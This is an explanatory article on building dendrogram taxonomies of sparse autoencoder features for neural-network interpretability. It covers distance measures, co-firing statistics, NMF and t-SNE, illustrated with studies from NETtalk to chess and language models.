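# Clustering Learned Features into Dendrograms as an Automated Taxonomy for Interpretability

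## Learned features, dictionaries and the idea of an automated taxonomy

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the network's internal activity into thousands or millions of components called features, far more than anyone can examine one at a time. An algorithm can group these features by similarity and draw the result as a tree, or dendrogram, with broad groups near the root and narrower ones near the tips. If the branches match recognisable topics, the tree works as a taxonomy of what the autoencoder found, made without anyone writing the categories in advance.

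### From activations to a dictionary

A neural network turns each input into one list of numbers per layer. The input might be a token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model, or a board position in a chess program. The list at a given layer is the input's activation there, and one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) studies the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. It starts from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks use the many almost perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If both are right, single neurons are a poor place to look for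 concepts. The Sonnet results are consistent with this, since for 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild these activations from a few active features at a time. It approximates an activation x by

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength on this particular input. The term b is a constant offset. The SAE computes each strength from the activation itself:

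fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

where eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and aᵢ another learned constant. Any feature whose sum comes out negative stays at zero. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, which pushes the SAE to leave most features off. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder vector to match. The full set of features that one SAE learns is its dictionary.

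One feature in the Sonnet dictionaries responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges and other monuments. It fires on the opening of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and on photographs of the bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues set its activation to ten times the highest value they had observed, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They picked this feature because it is easy to interpret, so it doesn't show what a typical feature is like.

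### Too many to read, and related to one another

The Sonnet study trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In a sample of ten million tokens, 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired, which leaves about 12 million live ones. A person working full time would need about 96 years to look at each of these for one minute, and a minute is too short to examine a feature properly. For the few features they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues wanted evidence that the concept is present when the feature fires, and that changing the feature changes the model's output in the expected way.

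In practice, researchers searched for features by running prompts on a topic and looking at which features activated, or by filtering for features active on one set of prompts and inactive on another. This works when they already know what to look for. They also had a language model write short descriptions of features, which made browsing quicker, but a person still cannot survey several million descriptions in no particular order.

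Two findings from the same study suggest that the features have inherent structure. The first is feature splitting, in which a feature of a small dictionary reappears as several narrower features in a larger one. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary became two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one, all close to the original in direction and related to it in meaning. The second is that nearby features within a dictionary tend to have related meanings, where distance is measured by the angle between decoder vectors. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

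So features seem to come in nested families, with some exceptions. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature fell into distinct clusters (immune deficiency, specific diseases, vaccines and laboratory techniques), but the neighbourhood of a feature for inner conflict had only loose regions without clear boundaries. Larger dictionaries also contained features with no ancestor, such as a group about earthquakes that matched nothing nearby in the smallest dictionary. Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. Any ordering of a dictionary therefore leaves out whatever the SAE did not recover from the model.

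### What a dendrogram offers

A dendrogram is a tree that records the merges made by a clustering algorithm. Suppose five features represent Alcatraz, the Presidio, the Golden Gate Bridge, the Isle of Skye and immunoglobulins. The algorithm starts with each feature alone and joins the closest two, say Alcatraz and the Presidio. The bridge might join that pair next, then Skye, and finally immunoglobulins. The height of each join shows the distance between the two groups being merged. A horizontal line across the tree divides the features into groups, which become fewer and broader as the line moves up. Because the same tree contains all of these groupings, the reader does not have to choose the number of groups beforehand.

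With a dendrogram of a feature dictionary, a researcher could start from a few broad groups, pick one, and go down into it as far as the question requires. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) gives another reason for clustering features, which is that reading them by hand takes too much labour, while using a language model means explaining one black box with another, with little scope for human supervision. Poupart calls hierarchical clustering a "frugal alternative" that needs only the features' numerical values and a distance between them. It groups the features but does not name the groups, and Poupart accepts that automated analysis cannot fully replace a human reader.

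### Clustering the insides of networks, 1987 to 2018

The idea is much older than the SAE. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, applied it to NETtalk, a network that learned to convert English spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech. He did so because inspecting units and weights directly, which worked for very small networks, was difficult or impossible with hundreds of units and tens of thousands of weights. For each of 48 phonemes, he averaged the activity of the network's 80 hidden units (the units between input and output) across a thousand new words. He then clustered the phonemes by how well their averages correlated. The tree split into two main branches, one containing only vowels and the other containing consonants with two exceptions. The vowels then divided by tongue position, although nothing in the training data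 described it. The consonants grouped more by spelling, so the sounds that the letter "t" can represent were grouped together.

In the better-known example, Elman (1990) trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences, which a program had generated from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word entered the network as an arbitrary code with no information about grammar or meaning. Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs, and divided the verbs by whether they take a direct object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, with humans separate from animals in the first group and food separate from breakable things in the second.

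Elman reported a concern, which he credited to Tony Plate, that such a tree might not show anything the network had learned. Words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, and the hidden units carry traces of earlier words, so averaging alone might group nouns together even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all of the more than 27,000 individual occurrences without averaging. No occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch, and the upper part of the tree stayed the same.

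That check addresses the averaging but does not answer a second objection. In *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chater and Conkey (1992) repeated the experiment, then clustered the words without a network, using counts of how likely every other word was to come next. The result was very similar to the clustering from their network's hidden units. They took this to mean that the network had successfully sampled the statistics of the text and that the tree displayed those statistics. Similarly, a tree built from how SAE features fire on a body of text or a set of chess games will partly describe the text or the games.

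Rosenberg and Elman clustered inputs and used the hidden units to describe them. A taxonomy of features must instead cluster the network's own components and describe them by their behaviour on inputs. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) grouped hidden units that had similar patterns of connections. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, grouped units by what they did. They measured how much a unit's output changed when they replaced one input with its average value, and how much each of the network's outputs changed when they replaced the unit's output with its average. They put these measurements in a table and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones. One of the smaller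 tables lists a few typical tasks, and the other gives each unit's share in each task. On data from three independent artificial networks, the method recovered the three parts. Watanabe and colleagues had no statistical method for choosing the number of tasks, so the user had to set it.

A tree avoids, or at least postpones, the choice of how many clusters to use. In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) objected that the earlier groupings could change greatly with the number of clusters, and that there was no criterion for choosing the right number. She instead described each hidden unit by its correlations with every input and output, and merged the units step by step into a hierarchy. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, she displayed the tree at 4, 8 and 16 groups. One of the four broad groups responded to dark pixels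 in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7, and it favoured the answer "6" over "7". The value of the finer divisions was less clear, since one group split into a subgroup that behaved almost exactly like its parent and another that was only weakly related to any output.

Watanabe acknowledged that different merging criteria give different trees, and that no one can prove one tree better than another without a mathematical definition of interpretability, which no one has. Her networks were tiny compared with a modern dictionary, but she expected large networks to cause trouble because the number of possible resolutions grows with the number of units. She suggested that a method should automatically pick a few representative levels.

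### The chess study

Poupart applied the dendrogram to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of the chess program AlphaZero. The network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses its output to decide which lines of play to explore. Poupart wanted features that relate to plans, so he trained the SAE on pairs of positions. For each starting position, he sampled a good continuation and some inferior ones, then joined the activation for the starting position to the activation for a later position in each continuation.

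He then divided the dictionary into common features c, meant to describe the starting position, and differentiating features d, meant to capture what sets a good line apart from a bad one. An extra term in the training objective enforces the division:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the two kinds of continuation. The first part is small when the common features have the same strengths on both. The second part multiplies each differentiating feature's strength on one by its strength on the other, so it is zero only if no differentiating feature is active on both.

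Poupart drew the training data from 200,000 positions in the archives of TCEC, a competition for chess engines. The dictionary has 2,048 features for activations of dimension 256, and about 73 features, or 3.5%, are active at once. The reconstruction accounts for 81% of the variance in the activations. One person could inspect every feature in about 34 hours, at a minute each, which makes this dictionary a good place to try a method intended for larger ones.

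Poupart shows one feature that seems to concern protecting pieces and another that seems to concern threats by a rook, and says that he cherry-picked them. Other features respond mainly to a single square of the board or to one particular line of play. It is also unclear how well the differentiating features separate good lines from bad ones. A simple classifier for this task reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common features. The paper's running text reverses the order, but the gap is small either way. A tree built on these features can group them by similar behaviour, but this evidence is only weak support for reading the groups as types of plan.

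The paper covers the clustering only briefly. Poupart applied NMF and then agglomerative clustering, the bottom-up merging that produces a dendrogram. He plotted the clustered features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together, and presented the dendrogram as "an automated taxonomy of our elicited features". He found clusters in the features' activation patterns but not in their decoder vectors, and many features looked like outliers. He also ran the same steps on test samples from the chess positions. The 100 clusters in that plot are clusters of samples, so they don't show how many groups the features form.

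Poupart does not give that number. He also omits other details a reader would need to rebuild the tree, including the linkage (the rule that turns distances between single features into distances between groups) and the rank of the NMF (the number of components it keeps). His released code may settle some of this. No experiment tests the main claimed benefit, that people could explore the dictionary more easily with the tree than without it. Poupart writes that the analysis "could be leveraged" for this purpose, so it remains a proposal with a worked illustration.

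Filling in the steps that the chess study passes over, the whole procedure runs in this order:

1. Choose what stands for each feature, either its activation pattern over a fixed set of inputs or one of its weight vectors, and choose a measure of distance.
2. If the resulting table is too large or too noisy, compress it, for example with NMF.
3. Merge the closest features and groups, one pair at a time, until a single group remains. The record of merges is the dendrogram.
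4. Cut the dendrogram into groups, at one height or at several.
5. Decide what to do with outlier features, which are not close enough to any group.
6. Draw the features on a flat map, using the groups as colours.
7. Test whether the groups hold up under other data and other settings, and only then give them names.

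## Choosing what stands for a feature and how to measure distance

A clustering algorithm takes a list of numbers for each feature and a rule for comparing two lists. Two people can start from the same dictionary, choose different lists or rules, and get quite different trees without either making a mistake.

### What can stand for a feature

The decoder vector is the candidate that needs the least computation, because it is already in the SAE's weights and can be read without running the network. Decoder vectors are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A high value means that two features push the reconstruction the same way. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that such features need not be active on the same tokens, and that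 one need not affect the other. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, they found 38,125 cases in which removing one feature from the update that a layer computes strongly changed a target feature after that layer. Each case also involved a feature from the layer before. In 88% of the cases, neither the removed feature nor the one from the layer before had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. A partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B gave 54%. These cases are links between layers, so they are weak evidence about whether decoder vectors are good for grouping features within one dictionary by topic.

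A decoder vector can also belong to a feature that almost never fires. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how such an SAE can learn the correct decoder vector for a feature but rarely keep that feature, because others are stronger on nearly every input. In a tree of decoder vectors, this feature would look just like its active neighbours.

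Using the encoder vector takes equally little compute, and it bears more directly on when a feature fires. The encoder and decoder vectors are not interchangeable. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. The figure is about 0.55 in early layers, and values for Llama-3.1-8B are much lower than Gemma's. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found angles of 24 to 50 degrees, which correspond to cosines of roughly 0.9 to 0.6.

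Zhang and Wang argue for using decoder vectors to find duplicate features. A language model's activations bunch around one average direction, and an encoder vector close to that direction would make its feature fire on almost everything. Encoder vectors therefore have to be nearly perpendicular to it, so two of them may be similar because of this constraint rather than a shared concept. This is plausible, but their measurements give it only limited support. The median angle to the average direction was 88 to 93 degrees for encoders and 90 to 94 degrees for decoders, so the constraint seems to apply to both about equally. The choice may also matter less than they suggest. When *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched features between two SAEs for Gemma, most features with a close match by decoder also had one by encoder, though a smaller group matched different features under the two methods.

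Activation patterns describe a feature by which inputs it fires on and how strongly. Collecting them requires running the network and the SAE over a body of text, images or games, and the result depends on what that body contains. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares features' activation patterns to measure how much separately trained SAEs differ. On a very small model trained on children's stories, the same SAEs differed 2.6% more when measured on stories about family than on stories about animals. About 64% of this gap came from changes in how heavily the SAEs used each feature, and 36% from changes in the similarities between features. The effect is small, and in three larger models the confidence intervals for the gap included zero. However, the two sets of texts were similar, and switching from prose to computer code would be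 a harder test.

Suvorikova and colleagues also proved that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other. Two features can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions. In practice the two measures often agree for close pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses decoder cosine partly because it takes less compute, and reports that, across two SAEs for GPT-2, the measures were related with an R² of 0.87 (where 1 is a perfect fit) for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. Those pairs are the most likely to merge early, but the upper part of a tree depends on pairs that are much further apart, which this figure does not cover.

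A simpler version of the activation pattern is the on-off firing record, which keeps only whether the feature fired on each input. It takes less storage and prevents features with large activations from outweighing those with small ones. But it also counts weak activations as much as strong ones. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a weak activation on another bridge would count as much as one on a direct mention of the Golden Gate.

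A researcher can also count how many inputs two features share among those on which each fires most strongly. Poupart suggests this as a second indicator alongside correlation. The overlap is easy to check, since people usually interpret a feature by reading its top examples. But two features could fire together on thousands of positions and still share none of their top 16 examples. If many inputs activate a feature almost equally, the order at the top is close to arbitrary.

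Features can also be compared by their written explanations. A language model describes each feature, and a text-embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions of similar meaning. This could group features for the same concept in French and in English, which would rarely fire on the same token. It requires an explanation of every feature, and mistakes in the explanations carry over into the tree. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret, since values between 0.25 and 0.3 evidently do not indicate a shared topic. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) lists a feature for "Let" and "Suppose" in mathematics next to its best match in another SAE, a feature for the word "immunohistochemical". Their decoder cosine was −0.06, but their explanations had a similarity of 0.25. For a feature about the letters "St" and another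 about the name Robert, the text similarity was 0.29.

*SAE-Xplainers* (2026) uses sets of rules, rather than free text, to explain the features of a model of extreme Earth events. It groups features whose rule sets overlap, then checks how often the features in a group fire together.

Finally, one can compare what happens to the network's output when each feature's contribution is missing. This comes closest to the feature's role in the model, but it needs extra runs of the network for every feature. Suvorikova and colleagues show how it relates to the cheaper measures. If the output depends linearly on the activation, the causal similarity of two features is

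activation similarity × cosine of their decoder vectors after the linear map to the output

Two features that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, however close their decoder vectors are. The map can also change angles, so features with perpendicular decoder vectors may still have the same effect on the output.

### Cosine and correlation

For two lists of numbers u and v, cosine similarity is

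cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so doubling every strength in a feature's list changes nothing. The simplest distance based on it is 1 − cos, which runs from 0 to 2. Another is the straight-line distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1, which equals √(2 − 2 cos). Both rank pairs in the same order but space them differently. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 give distances of 0.1 and 0.4 under the first formula, and about 0.45 and 0.89 under the second. The choice of formula therefore changes the heights in the dendrogram and, with a linkage that averages distances, can also change the order of merges.

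Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each list's own average:

r(u, v) = Σₖ (uₖ − ū)(vₖ − v̄) / √( Σₖ (uₖ − ū)² · Σₖ (vₖ − v̄)² )

Subtracting the averages matters most for features that fire often. Suppose two unrelated features each fire at strength 1 on a random 90% of inputs. Their cosine is about 0.9 because they often fire together by chance, while their correlation is about 0. For features that are nearly always off, the averages are close to zero, so the two measures are nearly equal.

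The usual distance is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two features. A variant, 1 − |r|, also makes the distance small when the correlation is strongly negative, which would group mutually exclusive features together. But sparse features rarely have strong negative correlations. If two features each fire on 5% of inputs and never together, the correlation between their on-off records is only about −0.05, so neither distance can easily distinguish mutually exclusive features from unrelated ones.

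With any distance formula, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 130 million pairs, and the largest Sonnet dictionary has nearly 600 trillion.

### Comparing on-off records

With on-off records, the distance between two features depends on four counts: the number of inputs on which both fire (a), only the first fires (b), only the second fires (c), and neither fires (d).

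Take a first feature that fires on 100 blocks of text and a second that fires on 80, with 60 blocks in common. Then a = 60, b = 40 and c = 20. The Jaccard similarity divides the shared firings by the blocks on which at least one feature fires:

J = 60 / (60 + 40 + 20) = 0.5

The phi coefficient is Pearson correlation applied to on-off records, and it also uses d. In a sample of 10,000 blocks, d is 9,880:

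φ = (60 × 9,880 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 80 × 9,900 × 9,920) ≈ 0.67

The table adds three other measures and repeats the calculation for a sample of only 200 blocks, in which d is 80. The last column is for two features that have the same firing rates in the 10,000 blocks but never fire together.

| Measure | Formula | 200 blocks | 10,000 blocks | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | a / (a + b + c) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
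| Dice | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Overlap | a / (a + min(b, c)) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Simple matching | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.70 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| Phi | (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)) | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.01 |

Subtracting any of these from 1 gives a distance. For the example pair, with 10,000 blocks, the Jaccard distance is 0.5 and the phi distance is 0.33.

The simple matching coefficient is a poor choice for sparse features because almost all of the score comes from blocks on which neither feature fires. Adding 9,800 such blocks raises it from 0.70 to 0.994, and a pair that never fires together still gets 0.982. Phi also uses d, but it levels off as such blocks accumulate, approaching a / √((a+b)(a+c)), about 0.671 here, which is the cosine of the two on-off records.

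Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, so choosing between them mostly affects the heights of the joins. The overlap coefficient is 1 whenever one feature fires only where another does. If a poodle feature fires on 10 blocks, all of them among the 1,000 where a general dog feature fires, the two have an overlap of 1, and so a distance of 0, but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.01. Overlap is useful for finding candidate general-specific pairs, but in a tree it may merge the two features at the bottom and hide the difference between them.

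Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared all five measures on an SAE with about 16,000 features for the language model Gemma-2-2b. They grouped the features by co-firing under each measure and then checked how well the groups matched the arrangement of the decoder vectors. Phi gave the best match, and every measure found a group of features for code and mathematics. This is a reason to start with phi, but only if the co-firing measure is meant to agree with the decoder vectors.

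*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead uses normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reduces uncertainty about whether the other did. It keeps the top 1% of pairs by this measure and obtains 814 clusters. Unlike phi, mutual information has no sign, so two features that fire together less often than chance predicts also score above zero.

### Settings that change the answer

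Each of these formulas also needs a threshold for when a feature counts as firing. The obvious threshold is zero, but Li and colleagues required a strength above 1. Strengths are not comparable across features, so a single threshold may remove faint noise from one feature and most of the useful activity from another. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each feature. In the worked example, if the first feature's 40 firings without the second are all weak and a higher threshold removes them, the Jaccard similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with no change in the SAE or the text.

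The unit within which co-firing is counted can matter even more. A feature for the greeting of a letter and one for its closing will rarely fire on the same token but will often fire in the same letter. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens because they wanted features that belong to the same document. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* builds separate graphs for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters, and a larger unit includes every feature found in any of its sentences. For images, the unit might be one patch or the whole picture. In the chess study, each sample is a single square, so features for the two ends of a rook's attack could fire in the same board position without ever firing on the same square.

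Larger units also make features co-occur more often by chance. In the SAE that Li and colleagues used, an average of 41 features are active on a token, so the average feature fires on about 0.25% of tokens. If it fired at random, it would appear in about 47% of 256-token blocks. Two unrelated features of this kind would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.31 and a phi of about 0. Real firings come in bunches, and the threshold of 1 removes some, so the actual rates are probably lower. Still, with large blocks, a moderate Jaccard value may mean only that both features are common.

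A larger sample helps mainly with rare features. Li and colleagues took up to four blocks from each of 50,000 documents, at most 200,000 blocks in all. A feature that fires in one block per 100,000 would appear about twice, and its similarity to any other feature would depend on those two blocks. If a feature never fires in the sample, phi and Pearson are undefined because the formulas divide by zero. Most features in the largest Sonnet dictionary would have had this problem.

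Counting tokens also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because tokens from the same document are related. Suvorikova and colleagues instead resample whole documents to estimate uncertainty. In one simulation, their 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time. The rate fell well below 95% when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates, which is likely with rare features.

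Many researchers therefore remove features that fire very rarely or very often before clustering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) kept features that fired on between 0.5% and 50% of 106,360 driving scenes. The lower limit ensures at least 532 firings for estimating a correlation, and the upper limit removes features that carry little information about any particular scene. This left 258 of 384 features, with 125 removed for firing too rarely and only one for firing too often.

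These limits would not suit every dictionary. A floor of 0.5% of tokens would remove the average feature in the Gemma SAE, so language models need a much lower floor or a unit larger than a token. Poupart counted 153 chess features that fired less than 0.1% of the time and 177 that fired more than 10% of the time, about one in six features in total. He writes that overly specific features should be removed.

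Removing common features can also leave out much of what the SAE does. Zhang and Wang found that in the median SAE, the ten most frequent features, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest share of activation also tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. Leaving them out will probably make the tree tidier, but it will also make the dictionary look better than it is.

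### A distance built for symmetry

Sometimes no standard distance captures the relationship a researcher cares about. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, contains families of features that detect the same shape at different angles. A person would put a feature that detects a curve in the same family as one that detects that curve rotated by 90 degrees, but the two features' decoder vectors may point in quite different directions.

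Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, designed both a dictionary and a distance measure to address this problem. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that reconstructs several related activations at once. Gorton gave the network 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images) and trained the crosscoder to predict the activations for all 32 from the activation for the original. Each feature's decoder vector has 32 blocks, one per version. Rotating or flipping the feature rearranges the blocks without changing the numbers inside them.

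The similarity of features i and j is the highest cosine over all of these rearrangements:

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ))

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the decoder vectors, and g is one of the 32 rotations and flips. If one feature is a rotated copy of the other, some g will line them up and the similarity will be close to 1. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, as with ordinary cosine similarity.

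Gorton displayed the features with UMAP, a mapping method similar to t-SNE. The map showed distinct clusters that largely matched the feature families earlier researchers had proposed for that layer. One cluster, for divots and corners, ran gradually from angular shapes to curved ones. A map of ordinary SAE features from the same layer, made with plain cosine, had some structure within families such as curves, but much less clear boundaries between families.

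This comparison changed the dictionary and the distance together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Gorton also judged the clusters by looking at the maps, without a numerical score. Taking the maximum over 32 rearrangements can raise a pair's similarity but never lower it, even when the pair is unrelated, so the values are not directly comparable with ordinary cosines.

An earlier version of the idea used an ordinary SAE, which would have helped separate the two effects. Gorton recorded each feature's activation on every rotated and flipped version of every image, then rearranged the entries within each image to compare features. The resulting vectors were too long to analyse easily, and Gorton reports no results for them. Both versions also require the researcher to know beforehand which transformations should count as leaving a feature the same. Rotations and flips are natural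 choices for images, but text has no equally obvious list.

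## Reducing with NMF and drawing with t-SNE

Poupart's pipeline for the chess features includes both NMF and t-SNE, which are easy to confuse because both turn long lists of numbers into short ones. NMF runs before the clustering and supplies its input, so it can change the tree, while t-SNE runs afterwards and only makes a picture. Treating the picture's coordinates as data and clustering them causes problems.

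### Factorising the activation table

Take a table X with one row per input and one column per feature, where each entry is the feature's strength on that input. A feature's activation pattern is its column, which may have hundreds of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. NMF approximates the table by the product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ WH

If X is an n × m matrix, W is n × r and H is r × m. The user chooses the rank r, which is much smaller than n or m. Each of the r components represents a set of features that tend to be active on the same inputs. W shows how much of each component an input contains, and H shows how strongly each feature contributes to each component. A feature's column of H holds r numbers, called its loadings, which can replace its activation pattern in the clustering. At rank 50, comparing two features means comparing 50 numbers instead of, say, 200,000, although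 the number of pairs to compare stays the same.

The algorithm looks for the W and H that minimise the squared error

‖X − WH‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)²

with no negative entries in either table. The classic method starts from random positive values and alternates two updates:

H ← H ⊙ (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W ⊙ (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

Here ⊙ and the division work entry by entry. The first rule is gradient descent with a particular step size. Gradient descent subtracts some multiple of WᵀWH − WᵀX from H. If that multiple is H / (WᵀWH) for each entry, the two H terms cancel and leave the formula above. Both rules multiply non-negative entries by non-negative ratios, so W and H stay non-negative. Lee and Seung, who devised the rules, proved that neither update can increase the error.

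For example, suppose texts 1 and 2 are about San Francisco and texts 3 and 4 are about immunology. The table shows the strengths of seven features on the four texts, transposed so that each feature has a row, followed by each feature's loadings from rank-2 NMF.

| Feature | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Loading 1 | Loading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
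| Alcatraz | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ferries | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vaccines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Antibodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clinics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this solution, W gives texts 1 and 2 a weight of 1 on the first component and texts 3 and 4 a weight of 1 on the second. With W fixed at those values, one update finds the loadings. If the bridge feature's loadings start at (1, 1), its entries are (1, 0) in WᵀX and (2, 2) in WᵀWH, so its new loadings are (0.5, 0). In a real run, W is also unknown, and updates to W and H alternate for many rounds.

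The bridge and Alcatraz features never fire on the same text, so their activation patterns have a cosine of 0, the same as for the bridge and vaccines. But their NMF loadings have a cosine of 1, because both features fire alongside ferries. Sparse features often have related meanings but few inputs in common, and NMF is useful for them mainly because its loadings can show these relationships.

However, NMF has made all three San Francisco features point in the same direction, so a tree built with cosine distance would join them at height zero and show no differences among them. Six of the seven features now lie along one of two directions, so NMF has in effect formed the two groups before the clustering begins. A clean dendrogram built on its output is therefore weaker evidence of natural groups than it looks.

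The scale of the components can also change the tree. Multiplying the first column of W by 10 and dividing the first row of H by 10 leaves the product WH unchanged, so the objective is the same for both versions. But the loadings of the dates feature change from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1). Its cosine with the immunology features rises from 0.71 to 0.995, and its cosine with the San Francisco features falls from 0.71 to 0.10. A feature that belonged equally to both topics would now be grouped with immunology. Rescaling every column of W to the same length before clustering, and adjusting H to match, keeps this arbitrary choice of scale from affecting the tree.

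### Choosing the rank, and living with the starting point

For the seven features above, the lowest squared error is 5 at rank 1, 2 at rank 2, 1 at rank 3 and 0 at rank 4. A common rule of thumb is to stop where the error stops falling steeply, which here is rank 2. Real tables rarely have such a clear bend. A researcher can also hide some entries of the table and check which rank predicts them best, or prefer a rank at which repeated runs agree. None of these methods shows which rank will give groups that people find useful.

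Choosing an NMF rank also means making part of the decision that the dendrogram was supposed to postpone, so Watanabe's objection to the earlier NMF groupings applies here too. Even with many levels, a tree built on two loadings per feature can't recover distinctions that require a third loading.

At rank 3, the example has at least two equally good solutions, each with an error of 1. One uses the extra component to separate text 1 from text 2, and the other uses it to separate text 3 from text 4. The bridge and Alcatraz features have a cosine of 0 in the first solution and 1 in the second. The random starting values determine which solution the algorithm reaches.

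With larger tables, the error has many local minima, and since the updates only lower the error, a run can get stuck in a poor one. Starting every entry at the same value doesn't help, because identical components receive identical updates and never separate. It is sensible to run NMF from several starting points, keep the solution with the lowest error, and check whether the other solutions produce a very different tree. Poupart reports neither this comparison nor a tree built without NMF, so it is unclear how much of the chess dendrogram's shape comes from NMF.

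### Signed data and semi-NMF

Non-negativity suits SAE activations because a feature's strength is never below zero. The components can only add up, so one cannot cancel part of another. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) treats NMF as one of several factorisations that differ in their constraints. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the components to be perpendicular, and k-means clustering assigns each sample to exactly one component. Applied to the seven features without first subtracting averages, PCA gives one component that covers all four texts and another that is positive for San Francisco and negative for immunology. Together they summarise the table correctly, but the second treats immunology as the opposite of San Francisco, so it does not correspond to a recognisable topic.

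Decoder vectors have negative entries, which NMF can't reproduce because the product of two non-negative tables has no negative entries. Adding a constant to make every entry non-negative changes the angles between vectors. For example, (1, −1) and (1, 1) are perpendicular, but adding 1 to every entry gives (2, 0) and (2, 2), which have a cosine of 0.71. A network's raw activations also have negative entries, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that preprocessing them for NMF may distort their structure. Most work on activations has used semi-NMF instead.

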